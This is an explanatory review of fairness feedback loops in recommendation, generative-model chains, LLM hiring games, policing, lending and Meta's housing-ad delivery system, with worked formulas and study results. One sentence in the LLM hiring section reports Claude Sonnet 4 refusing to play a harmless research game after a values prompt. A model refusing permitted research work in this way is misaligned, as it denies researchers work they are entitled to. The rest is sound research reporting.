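Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, simulated about three years of restaurant recommendations in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. In each area, 4,000 to 8,000 simulated residents followed the daily schedules of real people, taken from 2016 and 2017 GPS records. Whenever a resident went out to eat, the recommendation system suggested up to 20 places within a realistic distance that were not yet full, and the resident went to one of them. The system retrained every week on the previous four months of visits.

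The researchers compared four algorithms. UR-POI recommends the places a resident already visits most. ItemKNN recommends places that attract the same people as the resident's usual ones, and UserKNN recommends places that similar residents visit. Markov uses the whole population's habits to predict a resident's next stop from their last one.

The table gives the results for Boston. "Accuracy" is a standard score, from 0 to 1, for how well an algorithm predicts real visits that its recommendations did not influence.

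| Algorithm | Accuracy | Venues unvisited if trained once | Venues unvisited if retrained weekly | Income segregation if retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 0.322 | 15% | 46% | 0.353 |
| ItemKNN | 0.308 | 5% | 21% | 0.283 |
| UserKNN | 0.271 | 19% | 62% | 0.225 |
| Markov | 0.066 | 12% | 47% | 0.182 |
| Real visits | | | | 0.291 |

Under UR-POI, retraining accounted for about 31 of the 46 percentage points, or 67% of the loss. Across all four areas and algorithms, between 21% and 71% of venues ended up without visits, and retraining caused 55–75% of those losses. Every resident in the main simulations follows the recommendations, so a restaurant that goes four months without a visit drops out of the training data and cannot return.

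An unvisited restaurant may still be open and may have lost few customers, because the count covers only simulated residents, while tens or hundreds of thousands of other people in each area keep making their real visits. Each area also had more restaurants than simulated residents, so many restaurants probably had only a few simulated customers to lose. But a shortage of trips can't explain the result, because choosing at random among nearby places left only 3% of Boston's venues unvisited.

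To measure segregation, Weng and colleagues divide people into four equal income groups, using the typical income of their home neighbourhood. They then calculate how much of the company a person keeps at restaurants comes from each group:

segregation = 2/3 × the sum, over the four groups, of |group's share − 1/4|.

Someone who meets all four groups equally scores 0, and someone who meets only one group scores 1. Someone who meets the four groups in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% scores 0.27, slightly below the real average in Boston.

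In simulation, UR-POI, the most accurate algorithm, left people 15–21% more segregated than they are in reality. People often return to familiar places, so recommending those places predicts their visits accurately, but it also keeps them around the same people. The lowest income group was already the most segregated, and in Boston its segregation score rose from 0.360 to 0.413.

UserKNN and Markov mixed people of different incomes more than real-life visits do, but partly by sending people to the same restaurants, which left many others empty. Neighbourhoods that already had few visits lost the most, and poorer ones lost somewhat more than richer ones. A platform using UR-POI could improve both income mixing and the spread of visits by switching to ItemKNN, which is only 4–5% less accurate.

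### Moving less popular places up the list

Weng and colleagues also tested a re-ranking step called tail-boost, which a platform can add to its existing algorithm. For a venue that n residents have visited in the past four months, the new score is

(1 − λ) × original score + λ × rarity,

where rarity is 1/log(2 + n). The system first rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1 among the available venues, and λ sets the strength of the boost. Here is an invented example with λ = 0.35:

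| Restaurant | Original score | Recent visitors | Rescaled rarity | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 98 | 0 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

Restaurant B overtakes A, while C stays at the bottom because it suits the resident badly and isn't especially rare.

For each algorithm, the researchers chose the strongest boost tried in Boston that reduced accuracy by no more than 15%. The percentages of unvisited venues with tail-boost are calculated from the reductions they report.

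| Algorithm | Accuracy lost | Unvisited, retrained weekly | Unvisited, retrained weekly with tail-boost | Unvisited, trained once | Change in segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 11% | 46% | 19% | 15% | −7% |
| ItemKNN | 14% | 21% | 10% | 5% | −14% |
| UserKNN | 14% | 62% | 15% | 19% | −4% |
| Markov | 15% | 47% | 13% | 12% | +1% |

Tail-boost cut the number of unvisited venues by 54–75%, which offset most or all of the extra loss from retraining. It reduced segregation much less, and UR-POI still left people 13% more segregated than in reality, down from 21%.

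These figures come from one simulation per algorithm. Sets of five simulations at fixed boost strengths also showed large reductions in unvisited venues, but a weak boost (λ = 0.3) reduced segregation only under ItemKNN.

The boost works by treating unpopular places the same way for everyone. Matching each person's recommendations to their past share of unpopular places instead changed the number of unvisited venues by less than 10%. Most people's histories contain few such places, so matching them seldom required recommending more.

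Weng and colleagues never switched tail-boost off. Their algorithms use only four months of visits, so the losses would probably resume soon after it ended. This evidence suggests that tail-boost keeps the gap between popular and unpopular venues steady.

### Women in music recommendations

An earlier simulation came closer to testing whether an intervention could make itself unnecessary. For *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men, who agreed that platforms should promote more music by women. The researchers then studied a common recommendation algorithm using listening records from the music site Last.fm.

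Women made up about 25% of the artists recommended, the same as their share of what users already played, but they were much less visible. On average, the first woman appeared between seventh and eighth place, while the first man appeared between first and second.

The intervention moves every male artist down by a fixed number of places. Moving them down seven places roughly cancels the initial difference of six. In the simulation, users then played every artist in their top ten, the system added those plays to its records and retrained, and the cycle repeated 20 times.

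A shift of seven places raised women's share of recommendations to almost 2 percentage points above their original share of listening and made the ranking about 5% less accurate. A shift of 20 places raised the share by more than 6 points but made the ranking 15% less accurate.

Over the rounds, the re-ranking step had to move fewer and fewer artists, because the retrained model had begun to recommend more women by itself. One would expect this before a lasting break in the feedback loop, but Ferraro and colleagues did not remove the step to test whether the change would last. They also assumed that users play whatever is in the top ten, so putting more women there guaranteed more plays for women.

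### Suggested connections

Social networks are harder to fix this way, because both sides of a recommendation are people who can gain from it. In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022) simulated a "People you may know" feature for 1,000 members, 65% of them in a majority group. Majority members started with about 30% more connections than minority members. Members were more likely to connect if they were similar or had connections in common. Those with large networks used the feature more often and accepted more suggestions.

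Without an intervention, the majority's lead doubled to about 60%. Under demographic parity of exposure, which shows members of both groups at equal rates, the majority's share of exposure fell from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of the population. The gap in network size still grew, but more slowly, and minority members ended up with only about two more connections on average than without the rule.

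A second rule was meant to give the recommended members of each group the same average chance of gaining a connection. It did so, since 65.4% of the recommended people who gained a connection were in the majority. But every connection also enlarges the network of the person who received the suggestion. When both people in each connection are counted, the majority got 68.7% of the gains, which implies that about 72% of the people who received successful suggestions were in the majority. The rule did not change who used the feature, so the gap grew under this rule too.

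Equal exposure can leave the majority with larger networks even when everyone uses the feature equally. Akpinar and colleagues show this in a simpler model where people join one at a time and each makes one connection. Suppose 35% of members are in the minority, and everyone accepts 75% of suggestions from their own group and 25% from the other. The majority's networks end up about 13% larger than the minority's without an intervention and 8% larger with equal exposure, according to the model's equations.

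The long-run result in that model doesn't depend on the starting network, so no temporary programme could have a lasting effect. In simulations by Han Zhang and co-authors, which used a different network model, the effects of recommending connections could persist after the recommendations stopped. Some effects were harmful. For example, suggesting friends of friends made the number of connections per person more equal at first but less equal in the long run.

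### Models trained on other models' output

This kind of loop can also form without any users. A model trained on labels or images from an earlier model inherits that model's mistakes. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) built chains of models to study the effect on minority groups. In one set-up, each new classifier learned from labels assigned by its predecessor. In another, each new image generator also learned from its predecessor's images.

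The researchers used two datasets of digits, coloured to create artificial groups, and two of faces. In the classifier chains, accuracy on the digits fell by 10–15% over 40 generations, and the gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds widened. Checked against its predecessor's labels, each classifier seemed nearly 100% accurate and had almost no equalised-odds gap, so the damage would have been easy to miss. A lender who measures equal opportunity only among accepted applicants makes a similar mistake.

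Their intervention, STAR, changes the mixture of examples in each training batch. Suppose a batch has 100 images, and there are two groups and two classes, giving four categories. STAR then works as follows:

1. It draws a pool of 125 images, 25% more than it needs.
2. Existing models label each image with a group and a class.
3. It sets an equal quota of 25 images per category and fills as much of each quota as the pool allows.
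4. It fills any places left over with random images from the rest of the pool.

If the pool contains 60, 35, 20 and 10 images from the four categories, step 3 takes 25, 25, 20 and 10. Step 4 adds 20 more, all from the two largest categories. The batch ends up with about 41, 29, 20 and 10, compared with 48, 28, 16 and 8 in a random sample. The correction is modest, but STAR repeats it in every batch and generation.

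In the classifier chains, STAR reduced both fairness gaps on three of the four collections. On one set of digits, the equalised-odds gap started growing again after generation 15, while the demographic parity gap kept shrinking. STAR didn't improve fairness on the fourth collection, FairFace. The first generator had failed to produce adequate faces of any race except white, which left too few usable examples in the pool for quotas to help much.

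The generator chains deteriorated faster. Their images became useless for training classifiers after about 15 generations on the easier digits, 5 on the harder ones, and between 1 and 5 on faces. In one collection of faces, the minority group vanished. Applying STAR to the generators preserved more balance between groups but did not stop the collapse.

Wyllie and colleagues describe this as a worst case because each model's synthetic data came only from its immediate predecessors. When half the training data was real, the decline was much slower, although STAR also made less difference to the classifiers. Data that the model did not shape also weakened the loop in the 2026 restaurant study. When some of Boston's simulated residents ignored the recommendations and kept to their real habits, fewer venues went unvisited under every algorithm.

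### Recommendation as a control problem

Most of these interventions apply a fixed correction, whatever the current size of the gap. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* argues for borrowing from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems that respond to intervention. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target and adjusts the heating.

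A platform could do the same with exposure. Each time it ranks items, it adds a boost to the relevance scores of any group that is behind schedule:

boost = sensitivity × (exposure due by now − exposure received so far).

Suppose a platform wants a group of small creators to get 3,000 views in 30 days. After 15 days they should have 1,500 but have only 1,200. With a sensitivity of 0.001, the shortfall of 300 views adds 0.3 to the score of each of their videos, so one with a relevance of 0.5 now outranks a video from outside the group with a relevance of 0.7. The boost disappears when the group catches up.

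This intervention is backward-looking, and it sacrifices less relevance than requiring fairness in every list. If many of the small creators' fans visit at weekends, the platform can show most of those creators' videos then. Meta has used a controller based on similar principles in advertising.

The controller can't determine what the target should be. To choose one, the platform needs a model that predicts how creators and users will respond. The paper illustrates this with an invented platform where two groups of 100 users love creator 1, a third group of 10 loves creator 2, and nobody likes creator 3 much. Each user sees one creator per round, and creators who get less than about 10% of views tend to leave.

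The table applies the paper's numbers to rules strong enough to give creator 2 about 30 of the 210 views. Equal exposure floors guarantee every creator the same minimum number of views. Opportunity floors set each creator's minimum in proportion to how much users value that creator.

| Rule | Views for creators 1 / 2 / 3 | Total value to users |
|---|---|---|
| No floor, first round | 200 / 10 / 0 | 189 |
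| No floor, after creators 2 and 3 leave | 210 / 0 / 0 | 182 |
| Equal exposure floors | 150 / 30 / 30 | 152 |
| Opportunity floors | about 180 / 30 / 0 | about 179 |

Equal exposure lowers total value because the platform also has to show creator 3 to people who don't want to see them. Opportunity floors avoid this. The paper argues that fairness can improve a platform's overall performance over time, but in this example total value is slightly lower with the floor than it would be if creator 2 left. The argument for the floor here is that it protects the ten people in the third group, whose value per round would otherwise fall from 0.9 to 0.2 each.

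The floor would also have to be permanent. Without it, creator 2 would go back to 10 views out of 210 and probably leave. A temporary floor could have a lasting effect if exposure helped creators improve until they attracted enough viewers on their own. The paper mentions this possibility but doesn't simulate it.

### How people respond to a recommendation

Some of these simulations use real data, which makes them much more realistic. The restaurant study uses actual schedules and travel distances, and the music study starts from the listening histories of more than 100,000 people. But such records only show what people did before the simulated system existed, so the researchers still have to assume how people would respond to its recommendations. The paper on control systems lists the lack of validated models of these responses as a major obstacle.

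The assumptions often favor the intervention. In the main restaurant simulations, everyone follows the recommendations, and a visit counts the same in the training data whether or not the diner enjoyed the meal. Real diners who disliked an obscure restaurant wouldn't go back, so tail-boost might keep fewer restaurants in the data than it does in the simulation. One musician Ferraro and colleagues interviewed warned that users might leave a platform if it changed their recommendations too abruptly, but nobody leaves in the simulation.

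Researchers can at least check whether their results depend on a particular assumption. In their Boston simulation, Weng and colleagues varied the share of recommendations that people followed from 25% to 100%, and the algorithms' ranking on segregation stayed the same. In *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024) compared several models of how listeners choose songs and found that the re-ranking method affected fairness over time more than the choice model did. This makes the earlier music result more credible, although real listeners may not behave like any of the models.

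Simulations have also got the direction of an effect wrong. As Weng and colleagues note, several simulations found that recommendations can make each person's choices more varied but the population's less varied. A randomised experiment on Spotify found that recommendations made each person's choices less varied and the population's more varied.

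## Experiments that test whether the loops exist

Experiments can measure some of the responses that researchers have to assume in simulations. Each experiment so far has tested only one or two links of a feedback loop, covering a few dozen or a few hundred choices, several months of police patrols, or a single loan.

### Hiring from four invented groups

A language model that recruits workers could enter a feedback loop without any retraining, as long as its input includes the outcomes of its earlier hires. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), using a game that psychologists had designed for people. They presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2026.

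The model plays a consultant filling jobs in an invented city. Each of 40 rounds has a vacancy for one of 20 kinds of job, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor. The model picks from four applicants, one from each of four invented groups called the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It learns immediately whether the hire succeeded and earns a point for a success. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, so any way of choosing produces about 36 successes.

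The researchers divided the jobs into four categories, according to how competent and how warm people expect the workers to be. They then measured how strongly the model sorted groups into categories:

index = 2 − average entropy of each group's hires.

Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the group's hires in each category. A group spread evenly over the four categories has an entropy of 2, which gives an index of 0. If every group works in only one category, the index is 2. Random hiring gives an index of about 0.25, because each group gets only about ten hires, which rarely divide evenly among the categories.

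People who played the game scored 0.84 on average, and the leading models scored 1.39. A group with 77% of its hires in one category and the rest spread evenly would score about 0.84, and one with 90% would score about 1.4. *AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见* (快刀青衣, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the study, warns against reading the difference as 65% more discrimination in real hiring, since the researchers tested no real résumés.

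OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 1.83. Newer and larger models within each family sorted applicants more, even though they do better on a standard test for existing stereotypes. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

The groups that ended up in each category varied between runs about as much for the models as for people. This suggests that most of the sorting came from early successes and failures, since stereotypes from the training data would have produced similar groupings in every run.

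Wu and colleagues also had models fill single vacancies without feedback, and pooled 400 answers for each model. The index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. They took this as evidence that the models had no initial preferences, because random hiring scores 0.25. But that figure is for 40 hires. With 400, random hiring would score only about 0.02, so some models probably did have mild preferences. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the highest, 0.23, when it answered without reasoning first, and its sorting also varied the least between runs. Feedback may therefore explain less of its sorting.

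Existing stereotypes mattered much more when the researchers used White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and jobs stereotypically linked to each group. The two models they tested still sorted applicants strongly, but in much the same way each time.

In the basic game, sorting doesn't reduce the number of successful hires, and exploration can't increase it. Another version gave each group a 90% chance of success in its best category and 85%, 80% or 75% in the others. Afterwards, the two models tested could name the best group for a job only 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Doubling the number of rounds to 80 didn't help.

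However, the question is hard even if hires are spread evenly. With 80 hires, each combination of group and category would have only five results, and picking the group with the best record would be right about 39% of the time. Too little exploration can therefore explain only part of the models' poor performance.

The game tests only the data loop, because the applicants' chances of success never change.

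### Attempts to make the models hire more evenly

Wu and colleagues tried many remedies. The refugee task in the table asked models to place people in Canadian cities and had no points.

| Change | Effect on the index |
|---|---|
| Reasoning before each answer | Small reductions, often indistinguishable from chance; the lowest score was 0.89 |
| Making answers more random (a higher "temperature") | No clear reduction in three of four models; the fourth fell to 0.91 |
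| Removing points and changing the task | Still 1.13 for placing refugees and 1.26 for assigning soldiers |
| Lowering every applicant's chance of success to 10% | Large but uneven reductions; Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 without reasoning and 0.31 with it |
| Giving each job its own success rate, from 6% to 87% (GPT-4o only) | 0.82 without reasoning, 0.60 with it |
| Adding each refugee's age and education | Fell by 0.70 on average, though two models stayed at around 0.7 |
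| Adding each refugee's hair colour and tattoo shape | Fell by 0.42 on average |
| Asking the model to be fair, telling it that it values equality, or saying that the city values diversity | Some reductions, but inconsistent ones |
| Offering a bonus for varied hiring | Below the random level of 0.25 in almost every case |

When the researchers tested the three appeals to fairness separately, the instruction about the model's own values led Claude Sonnet 4 to refuse to play.

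The bonus worked best by far. For each hire, the model earned an extra

1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from that group in that job category).

A group's first hire in a category therefore earns one extra point, its second earns half a point, and so on. If the model fills ten vacancies in a category from a single group, the bonuses add up to 2.9 points. Spreading those ten hires as evenly as possible over the four groups earns 6.7 points. The successes are worth the same number of points either way, so varied hiring is always the better strategy.

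The low index is less impressive than it looks because the bonus directly rewards what the index measures. A model could earn the bonus while still estimating that the Tufa make the best doctors. Still, the result shows that a measurable incentive changes these models' behaviour more than a general request to be fair does.

The bonus can also reduce the number of successful hires if groups really differ. If a group has already had four hires in a category, another hire from that group brings a bonus of 0.2, while the first hire from a new group brings 1. That difference is large enough to justify choosing the new group even if its chance of success is 75 percentage points lower. Wu and colleagues confirmed that the bonus can reduce success rates when each group is best suited to a different category.

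The bonus stayed in place for the whole game, so the experiment can show only that it held the gap. Ending the bonus after 20 of the 40 rounds would be an easy way to test whether the sorting returns.

### The same game with people

The human version provides a cleaner test of whether the loop causes the stereotypes. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske's *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* compared participants who chose whom to hire with participants who watched the city's mayor hire at random. The groups of candidates were equally good in both cases, but participants who made their own choices saw larger differences between the groups in trustworthiness and competence than those who watched.

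Bai and colleagues then recruited 807 new participants to test three ways to encourage exploration. They paid a diversity bonus, lowered everyone's chance of success, or made two of the four groups unavailable in most rounds. All three made hiring more varied and weakened the stereotypes. Lowering the chance of success had the largest effect, reducing the perceived differences between groups by 0.69 on the researchers' scale. The bonus reduced them by 0.34, and making groups unavailable by 0.29. For comparison, the difference between choosing and watching in the first experiment was 0.34.

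Participants also made more varied choices when they imagined hiring new applicants. This is some evidence that the effect could outlast the incentive, but the choices were hypothetical and came from the same short study.

The participants were online workers, not recruiters, and real hiring decisions involve far more than a group name. Bai and colleagues warn that employers could face a backlash for paying diversity bonuses and that randomly making some groups unavailable raises ethical problems. Lowering success rates would be even less practical because employers want their hires to succeed.

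### People who learn from a biased AI

An employer might use human reviewers to catch an algorithm's mistakes before they enter the next round of data, but this safeguard is weaker if the reviewers gradually adopt the algorithm's bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether they do.

In their main experiment, people looked at 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The experiment had three steps:

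1. Fifty people judged 100 sets each.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on those 5,000 answers.
3. Fifty new people judged 150 sets alone and then another 300 with the model. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer, and could then change theirs.

| Who judged | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53% |
| Model trained on their answers | 65% |
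| New people, before using the model | 50% |
| New people, average while using the model | 56% |
| New people, last 50 sets with the model | 61% |

The last two figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the model's answer to the same set, so people had learned the bias and weren't just copying. The average rise over their earlier answers was large by the usual standards of psychology, with a standardised effect size (d) of 0.84.

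The model made the bias worse because the first group's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point lean towards "more sad", it reproduced that lean, but when they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it called every set of faces "more sad". If the faces don't help to predict the answer, a model is right most often when it always gives the more common answer.

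In a parallel chain that used people in place of the model, the bias didn't grow. The new participants called 51% of sets "more sad", about the same as before. They changed only 11% of their answers when another person disagreed, compared with 33% when the AI did. The AI label accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers presented other people's answers as an AI's, participants' bias grew, reaching 55% by the last 50 sets.

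In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving right. One algorithm overestimated it by about 25 points. After 30 trials with this algorithm, people's own estimates were about 2 points higher than before (d = 0.28), less than a tenth of the algorithm's bias. In a longer test with 50 other people, their bias averaged 5 points and increased over time (d = 0.72). Working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the effects were about the same size.

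The third task was closer to hiring. People chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28% to 27%. The difference between the two changes was moderate (d = 0.46).

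These experiments test two links, from people to an AI and from the AI back to people. Nobody trained a second model on the answers of people influenced by the first, so it is unclear whether the bias would keep growing, level off or fade. Glickman and Sharot also say further research must establish how long the bias lasts. One reason to expect it to fade is that people in the face task started with a small bias that disappeared with practice when they worked alone.

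An AI's stereotypes may not always push people in the same direction. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports both amplification and reversal of stereotypical bias. Its four experiments, with 782 people, used descriptions of people's characters from the language model GPT-3.5.

### Police patrols in Los Angeles

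In a field experiment, the decisions affect real people and real records. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes one that the Los Angeles Police Department took part in between November 2011 and January 2013.

Each day, an algorithm and a crime analyst separately produced maps marking 20 boxes, each about 150 metres wide, where they predicted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. The researchers then randomly chose which map to give to officers, who didn't know there were two kinds. The trial covered three police divisions for 167 to 239 days each, with 510 usable days in total.

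Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on days with and without the algorithm's map. They found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. On the days with the map, the total number of arrests was about the same in two divisions and slightly lower in the third.

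Inside the boxes, arrests about doubled on days with the algorithm's map, but more crime occurred in those boxes too. Arrests per crime were similar under both maps in two divisions. In the third, there were 8.5 arrests per 100 crimes with the algorithm's map and 14.9 with the analyst's.

This is useful evidence against the idea that officers immediately arrest a larger share of minority residents when they follow the algorithm's map. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result, but the random choice of maps limits how much that interest could have affected it.

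The trial is much weaker evidence about a feedback loop, because both kinds of day shared the same history. Every morning, the algorithm made its forecast from the previous 365 days of crime reports, including reports from days when officers had used the analyst's map. The analyst could also see the effects of earlier patrols that followed the algorithm's map. Suppose each day with the algorithm's map raised the minority share of arrests by 0.05 percentage points on all later days, whichever map officers used. After 100 such days, the share would be 5 points higher under both maps, and the trial would still show no difference between them.

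Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't guarantee the days are independent. They randomised days because areas differ in their officers and crime, which makes them hard to compare. But to detect a slow loop, police would probably need to keep each area on one method for years and give each method its own records.

The trial was also short compared with the algorithm's 365-day record. Even at the end of the longest run, days with the algorithm's map made up only about a third of that record, so a loop that needed several years to build up would hardly have started.

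The comparison also wouldn't detect a bias common to both maps. If officers are twice as likely to arrest a Black suspect as a white one for the same behaviour, they will probably do so whichever map they carry. Arrests would then be unfair on both kinds of day but have the same ethnic mix. Brantingham and colleagues say that their analysis can't show whether arrests were biased in general.

Arrests made up only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public, so stops and searches could have changed without affecting the result. The algorithm also used mostly crimes that victims report, which weaken the loop in the urn model. The researchers are less optimistic about systems that use arrests or crimes that police have more discretion over, such as the drug crime in the Oakland simulation.

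### Loans approved at random

Most of the lending models assume that approval changes a borrower's later prospects. A lender can test this by approving some people at random and comparing them with similar people it refused.

For *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African company that made four-month loans at an annual interest rate of about 200%. They randomly selected 325 of 787 narrowly rejected applicants and encouraged loan officers to approve them. The officers lent to only about half of the 325, but the researchers compared everyone selected with everyone not selected, so the officers' choices couldn't distort the comparison.

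Six to twelve months later, the selected applicants were about 11 percentage points more likely to have a job. They also had higher incomes and were less likely to go hungry. Credit records one and two years later showed no sign that the loans had harmed their credit scores, and some evidence suggested that the loans were profitable for the lender.

These people were just below the cut-off, so a fairness intervention would probably reach them first. The result supports Liu and colleagues' claim that a cautious lender refuses some people whom a loan would help. The loans helped despite their price, though a lender elsewhere might set its cut-off at a very different level of risk.

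In the United States, Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2023) found a more complicated pattern in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* They studied a $600 "credit-builder" loan at a credit union in St. Louis. The credit union keeps the money in a locked account until the borrower has made 12 monthly payments, so borrowers get a repayment record but no money to spend in the meantime. The researchers made the loan easier to open for a random selection of 1,531 members.

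On average, the loan had no clear effect on credit scores. Among people without existing debt, it raised the likelihood of having a score by about 24%. Among people who already had loans, scores fell slightly, apparently because the extra payment made it harder to keep up with their existing loans.

The two trials test different parts of the loop. The South African loans provided cash, so that trial mainly tests whether approval changes people's actual circumstances. The American trial mainly tests whether approval improves their credit record. The table compares the results with what the models assume.

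| Assumption | Where it appears | What the trials found |
|---|---|---|
| A loan helps some people just below the cut-off | Liu and colleagues, Jabbari and Wang | Supported in South Africa |
| A loan can lower a borrower's credit score | Liu and colleagues | Supported in St. Louis for people who already had loans |
| More approvals always help the group that gets them | Paaßen and colleagues | Contradicted in St. Louis for people who already had loans |
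| The effect of approval can be positive or negative | Zhang and colleagues | Supported by the two trials together |

Neither trial can confirm the exact numbers in a model. Random approval measures the average effect of a loan, which combines the gains of people who repay with the losses of people who default. If the gains and losses cancelled out, a trial would show no average effect, even though every borrower's score had changed. To estimate the gains and losses separately, researchers would need to know what would have happened to each borrower's score without the loan.

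The St. Louis result also creates a problem for a lender that sets its policy by group. Suppose half of group B's applicants have existing debt, and a loan lowers their scores by as much as it raises the scores of the other half. Approving more of B's applicants without regard to debt would leave the group's average score unchanged, while approving only those without debt would raise it. A lender using a forward-looking intervention therefore needs to predict effects for different kinds of borrower within each group, which requires much more data than estimating a single average for B.

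Both trials measured what one loan did to one set of borrowers. A feedback loop would also require the improved job or credit record to change a later lending decision, and that decision to change the borrower's prospects again. Researchers could test this by following participants in such a trial for longer and recording who applies again, who gets approved and on what terms.

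## Interventions that ran in deployed systems

Few dynamic fairness interventions have run in a system that makes real decisions. The largest began in January 2023, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started correcting who sees housing ads in the United States, under a settlement with the federal government. Two smaller cases are a correction to the waiting list for kidney transplants and a model that screened welfare applications in Amsterdam.

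### Who sees a housing ad

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience and a budget, but Meta's software selects which members of that audience see the ad, favouring people who seem likely to click. This can start a data loop, because people who rarely see housing ads can rarely click on them, so the software has little evidence that they might be interested.

In June 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta, alleging that its ad delivery algorithms relied partly on race, sex and national origin. They settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the law then allowed. It also stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing ads and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

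The system covered housing ads first. Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the VRS to employment and credit ads over the following year, although the settlement didn't require this.

### Measuring the gap

The VRS compares two sets of percentages. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ads, of any kind, that the target audience saw on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of this particular ad's impressions, meaning the times the ad appeared on someone's screen. Meta calls the gap between them "variance", although it isn't the variance used in statistics:

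variance = 1/2 × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

Here is an invented ad:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 48% | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| Difference | 12 | 15 | 2 | 1 |

The differences add up to 30 points, so the variance is 15%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 15% of the ad's impressions from Black users to everyone else. The formula halves the sum because each moved impression reduces two differences.

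*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta, 2023) relates this target to the static criteria. If being in the target audience counts as being qualified, a variance of zero amounts to equal opportunity. If not, it amounts to demographic parity.

The eligible ratio depends on how much each group uses Meta's platforms. Suppose an audience is half men and half women, but women see 60 ads a day and men see 40. The target is then 60% women. If a group used Facebook less because the platform served it badly, its target would fall the following month. The VRS can't correct that loop because its baseline moves with usage.

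Meta doesn't collect data on users' race, so it estimates the racial mix of an audience from surnames, postcodes and census statistics. To protect privacy, it adds random noise to the counts and updates them only after a batch of impressions.

### Raising and lowering bids

Each time there is space for an ad on a user's screen, the ads that could fill it compete in an auction. The VRS changes one part of a housing ad's score:

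total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality.

Suppose a housing ad with a bid of 2 and a quality of 1 competes with a shoe ad whose total is 3.5. Without a correction, the housing ad's total is 3 and it loses. Multiplying its bid by 1.5 raises its total to 4, and it wins. Meta's software sets these bids for the advertiser, who sees neither the bid nor the multiplier.

Timmaraju and colleagues used one fixed multiplier to raise bids and another to lower them. Judging by past auctions, the first would put a housing ad in first place about 40% of the time, and the second would put it last about 85% of the time.

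The controller responds only to whether each group is above or below its eligible ratio, so it applies the same correction to a gap of 1 point as to a gap of 20. The exposure controller for small creators described earlier differs in that its boost grows with the shortfall.

One controller handles gender and another handles estimated race. The system raises the bid only if both controllers vote to raise it. Otherwise it leaves the bid unchanged or, in the version that can lower bids, lowers it.

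### Learning without anyone's race or gender

The controller has to decide whether showing an ad to a particular user would narrow the gap, without knowing that user's race or gender. It gets only an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user's activity on the platform. Timmaraju and colleagues trained it in a simulator that replays logs of real auctions:

1. The simulator raises bids at random and groups the resulting impressions into batches.
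2. It scores each batch, adding a point for every impression that went to a group below its eligible ratio and subtracting one for every impression that went to a group above it.
3. A neural network estimates a value for each user in the batch. Training adjusts the network until these values add up to roughly the batch's score.
4. In use, the controller votes to raise the bid for any user whose estimated value is positive.

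For example, if women are underrepresented so far and a batch of ten impressions goes to seven women and three men, the score is 4. A single batch's score doesn't reveal which seven users were women, but over many batches the network learns which patterns of activity go with high scores. In effect, it learns to predict a user's group from their behaviour, but only accurately enough to steer the ad.

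Although the engineers describe the problem as a Markov decision process, their controller doesn't plan ahead. They assume that raising a bid doesn't affect what users do later, so the best choice for the current batch is also the best choice overall. The VRS is therefore a backward-looking intervention that corrects each ad's record so far. The assumption makes the learning problem much simpler, but it leaves out the data loop, in which seeing more housing ads changes what people click on and what the software predicts about them.

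### Simulated and live results

Timmaraju and colleagues tested the VRS in the simulator and then for two weeks on Meta's live platforms, with a control group each time. The table shows how much the VRS reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10%.

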